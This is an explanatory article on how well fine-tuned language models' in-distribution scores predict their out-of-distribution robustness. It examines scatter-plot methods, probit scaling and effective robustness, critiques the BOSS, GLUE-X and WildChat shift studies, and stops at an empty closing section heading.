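# Does in-distribution performance predict out-of-distribution robustness? Evidence from fine-tuned language models across many shifts

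## The question, the scatter plot and the measures

Developers usually build a language model for a particular job, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, by taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on labelled examples of the job. They then score it on examples held back from the same labelled collection. In use, the model processes text from other sources, and its score there can be far lower. Research on how these two scores relate across many models and kinds of text began in image classification in 2019 and reached language models a year later.

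A case from 2023 shows why the relation is hard to guess. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, introduced BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets for five language tasks. They trained T5-large, a Google language model that is now old, to label Amazon product reviews as negative, neutral or positive. On Amazon reviews that it had not seen, the model got 90.94% right. On film reviews from the website IMDb it got 92.69%. On DynaSent, a collection of short sentences, some of which people wrote on purpose to trip up a sentiment model, it got 47.38%, where blind guessing would get about 33%. (The IMDb figure probably flatters the model a little, since that dataset has only positive and negative reviews and the awkward middle category never comes up.)

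Suppose someone trains a better model that scores 93% on Amazon, two points higher than the first. Its IMDb score might also rise by two points. Its DynaSent score might rise by two points, by ten, or not at all. It could even fall if the new model gained its two points on Amazon by relying more on the habits of Amazon reviewers. We can't tell which of these will happen from one model's three scores.

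### Terms

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pre-trained model on labelled examples of one task. *In-distribution* (ID) performance is the score on held-out examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, here Amazon. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) performance is the score on the same task with examples from a different source or collected in a different way, here IMDb and DynaSent. A *distribution shift* is a pair of one ID dataset and one OOD dataset. T5-large lost nothing on the shift from Amazon to IMDb but 44 points on the shift from Amazon to DynaSent, so it makes little sense to call a model "robust" without naming the shift. A *testbed* is a set of models evaluated on the same ID and OOD test sets.

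"In-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" refer only to the fine-tuning data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used this convention even for models already trained on other data, but noted that such training makes the distinction less clean. The problem is worse for language models, because a pre-training corpus from the public web may well contain the "out-of-distribution" test examples. Yuan and colleagues concede that nobody knows which of their datasets are new to a large language model.

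Every score is also an estimate from a finite test set. With 10,000 examples, the 95% confidence interval is at most about one point either way. SST, another BOSS test set, has 1,067 film reviews, so the interval around T5-large's score of 75% is about 2.6 points either way. Small differences between models on small OOD sets are therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

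### The scatter plot

In the standard method, researchers train many models on the ID data, varying things like architecture, amount of data and random seed, and score each model on the ID and OOD test sets. They then plot one point per model, with the ID score on the horizontal axis and the OOD score on the vertical axis. A model on the diagonal has equal scores, so it loses nothing under the shift. For a model below the diagonal, the drop is the vertical distance from its point up to the diagonal.

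If the points lie near a straight line, four quantities describe the picture:

- The slope is the number of OOD points that go with one more ID point.
- The intercept sets the height of the line. Taken alone it is the OOD score at an ID score of zero, where no useful model sits, but with the slope it fixes how far below the diagonal the line runs.
- The correlation measures how tightly the points hug the line. Many papers give its square, R², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for.
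- The residual belongs to a single model and is its vertical distance from the line.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, produced an early set of such plots for language. They took over 100 models for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is a stretch of the passage. The models ranged from BiDAF to BERT and XLNet, all old now. The score was F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. The researchers then rebuilt the SQuAD pipeline on new sources, changing the source text and as little else as they could. On fresh Wikipedia passages the models scored within 1.5 points of their old results on average, with a slope of 0.92 and an R² of 0.99. The other three sources gave this:

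| Source of new passages | Average model drop (F1) | Average human drop (F1) | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

People did almost as well on the new passages, so the models' drops were not simply due to unanswerable questions. The Amazon row has both the largest drop and the steepest slope. Each additional point on Wikipedia went with 1.36 more points on Amazon reviews, so the gap narrowed as models improved. The opposite happens on the BOSS shifts where the points follow a single rising line. Yuan and colleagues report slopes shallower than the diagonal there, so the OOD score rises but falls further behind the ID score.

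A slope compares different models, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular way of raising the ID score, such as using a larger model or training for more epochs, will raise the out-of-distribution score by the amount the slope implies. That would follow only if all such methods moved models along the same line, which needs to be tested.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether a model "generalises" may be asking any of four questions, which can have different answers: whether its OOD score is lower than its ID score, whether the OOD score rises when the ID score does, whether the better model on one test set is also better on the other, or whether one can predict the OOD score.

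OOD score and the drop from ID to OOD can rank models differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two imaginary models, one scoring 80% ID and 75% OOD, the other 90% and 76%. The first has a much smaller drop, five points against fourteen, but the second has the better OOD score. Someone choosing a model to deploy on the shifted data would take the second, while someone studying how models cope with change would find the first more interesting. A paper that reports only the drop, or only the OOD score, gives one of these readers the wrong impression.

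Models that do better in distribution can also do better out of distribution, even if every model's accuracy drops under the shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for two image-classification benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But each additional point of accuracy on the original test set was associated with an additional 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set.

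The ranking hardly moved either. AlexNet, a network from 2012, was 64th on both the old ImageNet test and the new one. A few models changed places near the top, where scores differ by tenths of a point. The model in fourth place on the old test came first on the new one, and the old leader came third. If scores on one test always rise with scores on the other, the ranking stays the same whether the relationship is straight or curved. The right measure is therefore a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* uses Spearman's rank correlation instead of the usual linear (Pearson) one because progress on benchmarks is non-linear and flattens out near the ceiling.

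Rankings of recent language models often change from one benchmark to another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families, on 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Without further training, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs (ignoring ties). When the researchers first fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training data, tau rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. This suggests that unequal preparation accounts for much of the disagreement between current rankings. However, the benchmarks are different tasks and each model was trained separately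 for each one, so the study did not test a single fine-tuned model under a shift. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that rankings from the ImageNet period replicate surprisingly well across datasets, although accuracy values do not, while rankings of language models on multi-task benchmarks are fragile.

Predicting the value is the most demanding of the four because it needs small residuals. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in images of tissue samples, and the shift is a change of hospital. Miller and colleagues (2021) found that models with 95% ID accuracy on this task had OOD accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so ID accuracy barely helps predict accuracy at a new hospital. Prediction does not require a rising trend, though. If OOD scores fell along a tight line as ID scores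 rose, they would still be predictable.

### The probit scale

Recht and colleagues fitted their CIFAR-10 line on ordinary percentages:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

For a model with 93.5% accuracy on the old test set, the line gives 85.3% on the new one, and the measured value was 85.2%. For the best model, at 98.4%, it gives 93.6%, but the measured value was 95.5%. For any model below 43%, it gives a negative accuracy. Because accuracy must fall between 0 and 100%, a sloping straight line on a percentage scale can hold only over a limited range, and it tends to be inaccurate near the ends of the scale.

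The usual remedy is to stretch both axes before fitting. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy is the z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy, written Φ⁻¹. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The step from 50% to 60% covers 0.25 units and the step from 89% to 99% covers 1.10, which fits the intuition that the last few errors are the hardest to remove. A straight line on this scale has the form

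OOD accuracy = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept)

and can never leave the range from 0 to 100%. Miller and colleagues (the 2021 group) report that their lines were substantially more precise on this scale, or on the very similar logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds. Why the normal distribution should have anything to do with it is a matter for theory, and they offer a candidate explanation that belongs with the discussion of straight lines.

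An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let the slope be 0.8 and the intercept −0.6. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.842. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.673, subtracting 0.6 gives 0.073, and Φ(0.073) is 52.9%. The same steps for other models:

| ID accuracy | ID probit | OOD probit | OOD accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.253 | −0.397 | 34.6% | 25.4 |
| 70% | 0.524 | −0.180 | 42.8% | 27.2 |
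| 80% | 0.842 | 0.073 | 52.9% | 27.1 |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.425 | 66.5% | 23.5 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 0.716 | 76.3% | 18.7 |

When ID performance rises from 60% to 70%, OOD performance rises by 8 points, and when ID performance rises from 80% to 90%, OOD performance rises by nearly 14. These models lie on a straight line on probit axes, but on plain percentage axes they would lie on a curve that gets steeper, which a reader might mistake for a change in how the models learn. The step from 80% to 90% also shows that OOD performance can rise by more than one point per ID point even when the probit slope is below 1. Slopes on the two scales are therefore not comparable, and anyone who calls a relationship straight or bent needs to say which scale they are using. The BOSS plots use plain percentages.

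### Effective robustness

Since better models tend to do better everywhere, a high OOD score may reflect nothing more than a high ID score. Taori and colleagues proposed to subtract that part. Fit a line to baseline models, read off the OOD accuracy that it gives for the model's ID accuracy, and take the difference:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy on the baseline line at the same ID accuracy

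In the invented example, the line gives an OOD accuracy of 52.9% for a model with 80% ID accuracy. A model with 80% ID and 60% OOD accuracy therefore has an effective robustness of +7.1 points. A model with 90% ID and 66.5% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of zero, although its OOD accuracy is higher.

A model's effective robustness can rise when the model gets worse. If the task has ten equally common classes and the 90% model's answer is replaced with a random guess on one input in eight, its ID accuracy falls to 80% and its OOD accuracy to 59.4%. The line gives 52.9% at that ID accuracy, so the damaged model now has an effective robustness of +6.5 points. (Miller and colleagues describe this kind of mixing in *Accuracy on the Line* as an easy way to build models that leave a probit line.) For this reason Taori and colleagues pair the measure with *relative robustness*, which is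 the OOD accuracy after an intervention minus the OOD accuracy before it. The damaged model's relative robustness is −7.1 points, and a useful intervention should score above zero on both measures. The problem also occurs in practice. On a test of small changes between video frames, image models trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, while the average relative robustness for ResNet-50 models, a common image network, was −8.5.

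Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the baseline. Taori and colleagues used 78 ImageNet models trained on the standard data without special robustness techniques. A different set could give a different line, and therefore a different effective robustness for the same model. When the baseline models don't follow a line or curve, as on Camelyon17, there is no meaningful baseline to subtract.

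### Where the method came from

The first of these plots came out of a different concern, that image classifiers' test scores had become inflated. Many researchers suspected this by 2019, after about a decade of tuning models against the same public test sets. Recht and colleagues divided the difference between an old and a new test score into three parts: an adaptivity gap from tuning models to the old test set, a distribution gap from real differences between the two sets, and sampling error. If tuning had caused the drop in scores, the latest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images instead, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new candidate images. The 2020 SQuAD study ran the same check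 on language and found no sign of such inflation there either.

The straight line was a by-product of that work, but Taori and colleagues used it as a baseline for measuring robustness. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques intended to improve robustness did little on natural shifts after accounting for ID accuracy. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, though it did not always help.

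*Accuracy on the Line* then tested how general the pattern was, using more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. On several shifts the fit was close to perfect: R² was 0.997 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on one replication of the test set and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite photographs from later years. The paper's title has since become a name for the general finding that, on many shifts, the ID and OOD accuracies of different models lie close to one line. But the paper itself states that not all distribution shifts have linear trends. Besides Camelyon17, it reports an exception for CIFAR-10 images with plain Gaussian noise added, where the linear trend largely disappeared (R² of 0.44). The trend was strong again when the noise had the same covariance as the images (0.93).

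The plot remains in use for current architectures, with other quantities on the axes. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, worked with more than 6,000 checkpoints of Llama, GPT and Mamba models and plotted losses instead of accuracies, where a loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text. Their horizontal axis is the loss on general web text and their vertical axis the loss on the correct answers of benchmarks such as HellaSwag and MMLU. The points follow a curve of the form

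benchmark loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on the given corpus can reach, and K and κ come from the fit. Changing the pre-training corpus moved the curve a good deal, while changing the architecture or the size hardly did. These models had no task-specific fine-tuning, and the researchers note that they lacked paired ID and OOD datasets and so took every combination of general text and benchmark. Their result carries the method over to modern language models, but it leaves open what happens to such a model after fine-tuning on one labelled dataset.

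## How models and test sets are chosen

The 2020 SQuAD study found that scores on passages from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon rose almost linearly with scores on SQuAD. Three years later, Yuan and colleagues considered the same collection, under the name SQuAD Shifts, for BOSS but left it out because a T5 model that scored 93.1 F1 on SQuAD still scored 89.0 on it. They chose three harder question-answering sets instead, and on those, OOD scores rise slowly at first and then quickly as SQuAD scores improve. The two studies also used different models, so the choice of test sets may not fully explain the difference in results.

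### The BOSS protocol

Yuan and colleagues gathered candidate datasets for each task and chose among them by three rules:

- The ID set should be large and diverse, so that a model can learn the task from it and not just the habits of one narrow source.
- The OOD sets should come from different text sources and have low similarity to the ID set.
- Among the candidates that remain, those with the largest drop in score are preferable.

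They measured the similarity of datasets with SimCSE, a model that turns texts into vectors that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. They averaged the vectors in each dataset to get its centroid, then multiplied the cosine of the angle between two centroids by 100. Two datasets whose centroids point in the same direction score 100.

For sentiment analysis, the rules led to a different choice of datasets from earlier work, which often paired SST with IMDb. For example, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained on each and tested on the other in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). SST has short reviews by professional critics and IMDb has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers, but both are about films, and their similarity is 84.62. Yuan and colleagues considered this too small a shift. They chose Amazon reviews as the ID set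 because of its size and its 29 product categories. They rejected IMDb as an OOD set because the model's performance did not drop on it, and kept DynaSent, SemEval (a collection of tweets) and SST.

The full suite is below, with a fine-tuned model's score in brackets. Named entity recognition means finding and classifying names, such as those of people, places and organisations.

| Task | ID set | OOD sets |
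|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon (90.9) | DynaSent (47.4), SemEval (49.9), SST (75.2) |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments, from a news site (87.2) | AdvCivil (57.5), Implicit Hate (63.8), ToxiGen (68.8) |
| Natural language inference | MNLI (89.4) | ANLI (36.2), ContractNLI (37.1), WANLI (63.3) |
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD, from Wikipedia (79.9) | CoNLL (69.1), E-NER (48.0), WNUT (45.5) |
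| Question answering | SQuAD (93.1) | AdvQA (51.2), NewsQA (63.8), SearchQA (37.5) |

Yuan and colleagues use DeBERTa for named entity recognition and T5 for all other tasks. The model size is uncertain because they attribute the same scores to the large version in one place and the base version in another.

The similarity rule had no fixed cut-off. Yuan and colleagues rejected Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, with a similarity of 73.5 to SQuAD, but accepted CoNLL with 73.8 to Few-NERD, in a task that had only five candidates. In natural language inference, they excluded SNLI at 47.4 but kept WANLI at 85.2, reasoning that some similarity was expected because WANLI was built from MNLI. They made the same exception for AdvCivil (95.2) and AdvQA (96.3).

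Similarity also predicts difficulty poorly. Of the seven candidates for question answering, the model's score fell 42 points on AdvQA, the most similar to SQuAD, and 4 points on SQuAD Shifts, the least similar.

### Four ways to vary the ID score

A plot needs models with widely different ID scores. Yuan and colleagues produced them by changing four things:

- **Model size.** They used the small, base and large versions of T5 and DeBERTa.
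- **Training steps.** They tested each model before any training, at every tenth of the first epoch (one pass through the data), and then after each full epoch.
- **Training examples.** They drew K random examples per class and repeated the draw five times for every K. For question answering they drew K questions.
- **Tunable parameters.** They froze the original model and trained only adapters, small modules inserted into it. In question answering, even tiny adapters gave a high ID score, so they switched to soft prompts, which are trainable vectors placed in front of the input.

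For each shift, they plotted all the points together and fitted straight or bent lines through them. Pooling the points assumes that the relationship between in-distribution and OOD scores is the same for all four methods. But a small T5 trained on all the data, a large T5 stopped early, a large T5 trained on few examples, and a large T5 with most of its weights frozen may have learned quite different things even if they all score 80% on MNLI. If their OOD scores differ, no single curve describes them, and the shape of the pooled plot depends on how many points each method contributes and where on the axis they lie.

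Pooling results from models of different sizes can mislead. Suppose further training raises a small model from 60% to 70% ID and from 45% to 50% OOD, and a large one from 72% to 82% ID and from 40% to 50% OOD. Both models improve throughout, but in the pooled results, the OOD score rises, falls by ten points and rises again as the ID score increases. A reader may mistake the fall for a stage that every model goes through.

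The sentiment plots in BOSS give some reason to worry about this assumption. They show a shallow line that mainly fits T5-small and starts at an ID accuracy of about 60%, and a steeper line for T5-base and T5-large that starts at about 85%. The two lines could reflect a bend in a single relationship or two kinds of model. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are also nearly the same model, so the points are not independent, and a plot with many points may come from few training runs. To test the assumption, researchers need to compare models by size, data and training method separately. A 2022 testbed of about 350 question-answering models allows this for some of these factors.

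### What the choice of hard sets does

In the four tasks other than sentiment, the model's score dropped by an average of 34 points on the twelve OOD sets that Yuan and colleagues chose, compared with 13 points on the thirteen they rejected. Choosing harder sets makes sense for a benchmark meant to measure progress, because a test that models already pass can't show improvement. But it makes BOSS a poor sample of the shifts likely in deployment.

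The selection rule also affects the shape of the plots. A test set was included partly because a fully trained model did badly on it, so the right-hand end of its plot had to be low. A shift on which strong models score nearly as well as they do in-distribution had little chance of being selected. Shallow slopes are therefore partly a product of the selection rule, and one can't conclude from BOSS that they are typical of language tasks.

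Several of the sets are adversarial, meaning their examples were made to defeat a model. Yuan and colleagues wanted one such set for each language-understanding task, so they built AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments from Civil Comments. Three annotators then removed examples whose meaning or label had changed. AdvCivil has only 823 examples, so a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.4 points. AdvQA combines questions that people wrote to fool several particular models. Low scores on adversarial sets are partly due to how the examples were made, so they are weaker evidence of how a model handles an ordinary change of source.

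Later work has reused these choices. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS as a frequent choice for OOD evaluation. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) uses the BOSS sentiment and toxicity sets and calls datasets OOD when the ID model struggles on them, without investigating what makes them hard. That definition would exclude shifts that models handle well.

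### Labels, outliers and contamination

A model's score can drop on a new test set because the proportions of the labels differ, as well as because the text does. Yuan and colleagues balanced the Amazon training data, with 10,000 reviews for each of the three labels, but don't mention balancing the Amazon test set. Their results for larger models suggest that its labels are very unbalanced. Without fine-tuning, T5-3B scored 84.55% on Amazon, 33.63% on DynaSent, 34.27% on SemEval and 37.68% on SST, and adding worked examples to the prompt changed none of these scores. A model that always answers "positive" would produce this pattern if about 85% of the Amazon test reviews were positive and the other sets had roughly equal classes. In that case, the fine-tuned model's 90.9% on Amazon would be only about six points higher than the score from always answering "positive".

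Differences in class balance could have a large effect on the drop in accuracy. A model that classifies 95% of positive reviews and 70% of other reviews correctly would score 91% on a test set that is 85% positive, but 78% on one split equally among three classes. It would lose 13 points without any change in the kind of text.

In toxicity detection, LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, scored 89.70% on Civil Comments and 20.17% on AdvCivil, while T0-3B, with instructions only, scored 10.60% and 80.92%. The two models' scores add up to about 100% on each test set, which would happen if LLaMA-7B nearly always answered "benign" and T0-3B nearly always answered "toxic". If so, about 90% of Civil Comments test examples are benign and about 80% of AdvCivil examples are toxic. A model could then improve on Civil Comments and get worse on AdvCivil just by answering "benign" more often. This matters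 for interpreting Yuan and colleagues' finding that AdvCivil performance falls as Civil Comments performance rises.

Labels may also differ in meaning between datasets. Civil Comments counts a comment as toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5, but Implicit Hate counts a tweet as toxic only if it is hateful. A comment that is rude but not hateful could therefore be toxic by the first standard and non-toxic by the second.

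Miscoded labels can make a shift look much harder than it is. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023) reports that BERT, after training on IMDb, scored 90% on IMDb, 87% on Yelp and 17% on SST-2, the two-label version of SST, which also consists of film reviews. Guessing would score about 50%, so 17% suggests that the positive and negative codes were swapped. If so, the corrected score would be 83%.

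Yuan and colleagues write that they checked the points in BOSS by hand and removed outliers to make the fitted lines clearer, but they describe no rule for what counted as an outlier. Points far from the line are the main evidence against a single line, so it is hard to interpret how tightly the published lines fit. Their code repository, *ood nlp*, has scripts for selecting the datasets and for varying examples, steps and tunable parameters, so others could repeat the runs and keep every point. The abstract of the proceedings version reports the same five tasks, 20 datasets and three types of relationship as the preprint, so the design does not appear to have changed.

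Contamination, the presence of test examples in pre-training data, is harder to fix. Models with the largest corpora may benefit most from it, which would place them above the others on a scatter plot for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the only confirmed shift for a large language model is a shift in time, which requires test data published after the model's pre-training data ends.

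### GLUE-X

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the training data for eight tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and adds 15 OOD test sets. Most are popular public datasets with the same kinds of label as the original task. The test sets did not have to differ much from the training data or cause a large drop in performance, so the suite includes SST-2 with IMDb and MNLI with SNLI, two pairings that Yuan and colleagues thought too easy or too similar.

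Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models, including BERT, T5, GPT-2 and ELECTRA, which are all old now, using settings chosen by grid search. They also tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 through prompts. The fine-tuned models' ID scores vary mainly because the pre-trained models differ, not because some had less training. Averaged over tasks, these scores ranged from 79.3 for GPT-2 to 89.2 for ELECTRA-large. OOD scores were on average 20% lower in relative terms. The best model scored 74.6 OOD, compared with 80.1 for human annotators.

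Yang and colleagues found a linear relation between ID and OOD performance in most cases. This doesn't contradict the bends in BOSS, because a plot of well-trained models covers only high ID performance and would not show a bend that occurs among weak or half-trained models.

The claims in GLUE-X changed along with its test sets. In an earlier version, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used 13 OOD sets and tested some entailment models on paraphrase data, which changes the task as well as the text. They stated that the relation between in-distribution and OOD performance was strictly linear for discriminative models such as BERT and inverse for generative ones such as GPT-2. By 2023 they had removed that claim from the corresponding passage, replaced several datasets and changed how they averaged scores.

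The robustness ranking, which orders models by proportional loss, changed a lot between the two versions. T5-large rose from ninth of 16 models to second of 19, and the smallest GPT-2 fell from seventh place to last. The datasets and the averaging both changed, and their effects can't be separated, but a ranking that moves this much is weak evidence about the models themselves.

### Shifts in user prompts

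Neither suite contains the kind of text that people send to chatbots. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped the English opening prompts by date, type of user (how early someone first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day) and location. Pairing these groups gave 192 shifts: 64 in time, 56 between user groups and 72 between places. They then fine-tuned three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B, on each of 27 ID sets, giving 81 models.

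For every shift they also trained an "oracle" by fine-tuning the same base model on other prompts from the group that supplied the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which model answered each of 100 prompts better. In the table below, MAUVE measures how similar the two sets of prompts are, from 0 to 1. Random samples of WildChat score 0.96 against each other.

| Shift | MAUVE | ID model loses to oracle | ID model wins |
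|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The ID model lost 73% of comparisons overall. This loss rate does not measure the drop in quality, since a model could lose most comparisons by a small margin.

The size of the shift doesn't explain the differences between the rows. Prompts from different user groups are slightly more alike than prompts from different months, yet the loss rate is twice as high for user groups. The design may account for part of this. In the time comparisons, the oracle's training data come from all months up to the test month, including the months the ID model's data come from, so the two models have a lot in common. In the other comparisons, their data come from separate groups. Seegmiller and Preum observe that heavy users send many variants of the same template, so the training data for an oracle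 trained on such users may include near-copies of the test prompts. Although they restricted the data to English, one of their representative prompts from Paris is in French, so some of the shift between places may be a change of language.

Dated prompts come closer to the temporal test that Yuan and colleagues asked for, but they don't rule out contamination. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, after the last WildChat prompt, and its makers may have trained it on public chat data. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, showed much less shift than MAUVE did. Seegmiller and Preum suspect this is because of the vast amount of pre-training data.

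The study does not report an ID-OOD relationship. It compares each ID model with an oracle on the shifted prompts but gives no matching score on held-out prompts from the model's own group, so an ID-OOD plot would have no values for its horizontal axis. The study does relate the size of the shift to the loss rate, and both grow as the gap in months gets longer. Even with ID scores, a plot for any one shift would have only three points, one for each base model. An ID-OOD plot needs many models on the same pair of datasets, but Seegmiller and Preum deliberately used their computing budget for more pairs rather than more models.

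## Straight-line relationships and why they arise

On eight of the 15 shifts in BOSS, the OOD score rises with the ID score along a straight line, a pattern Yuan and colleagues call Type I. These are all three sentiment shifts, all three named-entity shifts and two of the three toxicity shifts (on the third, to AdvCivil, the OOD score falls as the ID score rises). They take this to mean that what a model learns about the task from one source carries over to others, much as in the image studies. Some of the eight plots, though, have a more mundane explanation.

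### The lines in BOSS

Named entity recognition is the clearest case. A model that has learned nothing finds no names and has an F1 near zero on any dataset, so all three lines should start near the origin. Yuan and colleagues do not report slopes, but straight lines from the origin to the fully trained DeBERTa's scores would have slopes of 0.86 for CoNLL (news), 0.60 for E-NER (legal documents) and 0.57 for WNUT (social media). The gap between ID and OOD scores grows from near zero to 11, 32 and 34 points. This growth is almost inevitable, because both scores start near zero and the benchmark favours test sets on which the trained model does badly.

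On the toxicity shifts to Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, weak models score higher OOD than ID. The line starts above the diagonal but has a shallower slope, so it eventually crosses it. The mix of labels could explain this without barely trained models being better at judging hateful tweets than the news comments they were learning from. T0-3B, which seems to have answered "toxic" nearly every time, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments, 38.5% on Implicit Hate and 44.2% on ToxiGen, so those are probably about the shares of toxic examples in the three sets. A model that always answers "benign" would then score about 89%, 62% and 56%. Models that answer at random, with some fixed probability of "benign", fall on the straight line between the always-"toxic" and always-"benign" scores. Its slope is 0.29 for Implicit Hate and 0.15 for ToxiGen, and it crosses the diagonal at 50%.

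The fine-tuned T5 scored 87.2% on Civil Comments and 63.8% on Implicit Hate. The Implicit Hate score is only about three points above the line for random answers, so nearly all of the rise on that dataset could come from models learning to answer "benign" more often rather than from transferred knowledge about toxicity. On ToxiGen, the same model scored 68.8%, about 13 points above the corresponding line, so it does seem to have learned something that carries over.

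### Two lines in the sentiment plots

T5-small and the larger models follow separate lines on the sentiment shifts, but Yuan and colleagues count these shifts as straight-line relationships too, because both lines rise.

Suppose a team had trained only T5-small and wanted to forecast how a larger model would do on SST. The small models' numbers here are invented, for lack of published slopes. Say that on their line, SST accuracy rises from 50% to 60% as Amazon accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, a slope of 0.4. Extended to the 90.9% that T5-large reached on Amazon, the line gives 62.4% on SST. T5-large actually scored 75.2%. The team would have correctly predicted a higher OOD score but badly underestimated the gain. They would also have expected the gap between ID and OOD accuracy to widen with every point of ID accuracy, as it does on any line with a slope below 1. They could not have detected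 the problem from the small models' scores, which could lie very close to their own line.

The steeper line begins at about 85% on Amazon, and this may again be a matter of labels. T5-3B had about the same score before fine-tuning, probably from answering "positive" every time. If T5-base and T5-large start out the same way, their line begins at the score for a constant answer and ends at the score of a working classifier. T5-3B shows how steep such a line can be:

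| T5-3B | Amazon (ID) | SST | DynaSent | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 84.6% | 37.7% | 33.6% | 34.3% |
| After fine-tuning on all the data | 90.6% | 74.1% | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| Gain in points | 6.1 | 36.5 | 17.5 | 16.7 |

A 6-point gain on Amazon came with a 36-point gain on SST. Much of the learning doesn't show up in the in-distribution score, because a model that always answers "positive" already scores well on a mostly positive test set.

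Pooling models of different sizes is safer in the image results. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues varied the size and settings of CIFAR-10 models, how long they trained, and how much of the training data they used (from 1% to 80%). Each change moved models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99. The sentiment plots suggest that T5 models of different sizes don't fall on the same line, although a testbed like the one with about 350 question-answering models is better for checking this.

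### GLUE-X

In GLUE-X, each of the 19 fine-tuned models contributes one data point per task. Yang and colleagues report a linear relation in most cases but give no coefficients, so the correlations below are calculated from the scores in their tables.

| Task | ID scores | OOD scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 82–90 | 70–78 | 0.98 |
| RTE (inference) | 65–90 | 59–82 | 0.95 |
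| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 82–88 | 66–81 | 0.95 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 89–94 | 74–82 | 0.92 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 44–74 | 10–38 | 0.88 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91–97 | 82–95 | 0.85 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 89–91 | 65–77 | 0.71 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 85–93 | 58–73 | 0.60 |

Yang and colleagues describe the relation on MRPC as inverse in one place and as extremely weak in another. Their scores show a moderate positive correlation, though with only 19 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

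The paraphrase tasks show that a general upward trend can be little help in choosing a particular model. T5-base and XLNet-large have the same ID score on QQP, 90.06, but their OOD scores are 73.2 and 65.3. On MRPC, T5-small has a lower ID score than ELECTRA-base (89.1 against 91.1) but an OOD score 12 points higher. On QQP, this is partly because the ID scores of all 19 models are within two points of each other, so small chance differences in training or sampling can reorder them.

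The correlation of 0.98 on MNLI somewhat overstates how well ID scores predict OOD scores. The OOD score is an average over three datasets, including MNLI's own "mismatched" test set, which Yuan and colleagues thought too similar to the ordinary one to be worth using. Averaging can also hide a drop on one dataset if scores rise on the others. Still, the slope is about 1.0, so among these models ID gains came with equally large OOD gains, and the gap stayed at about 12 points.

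### SQuAD models on new passages

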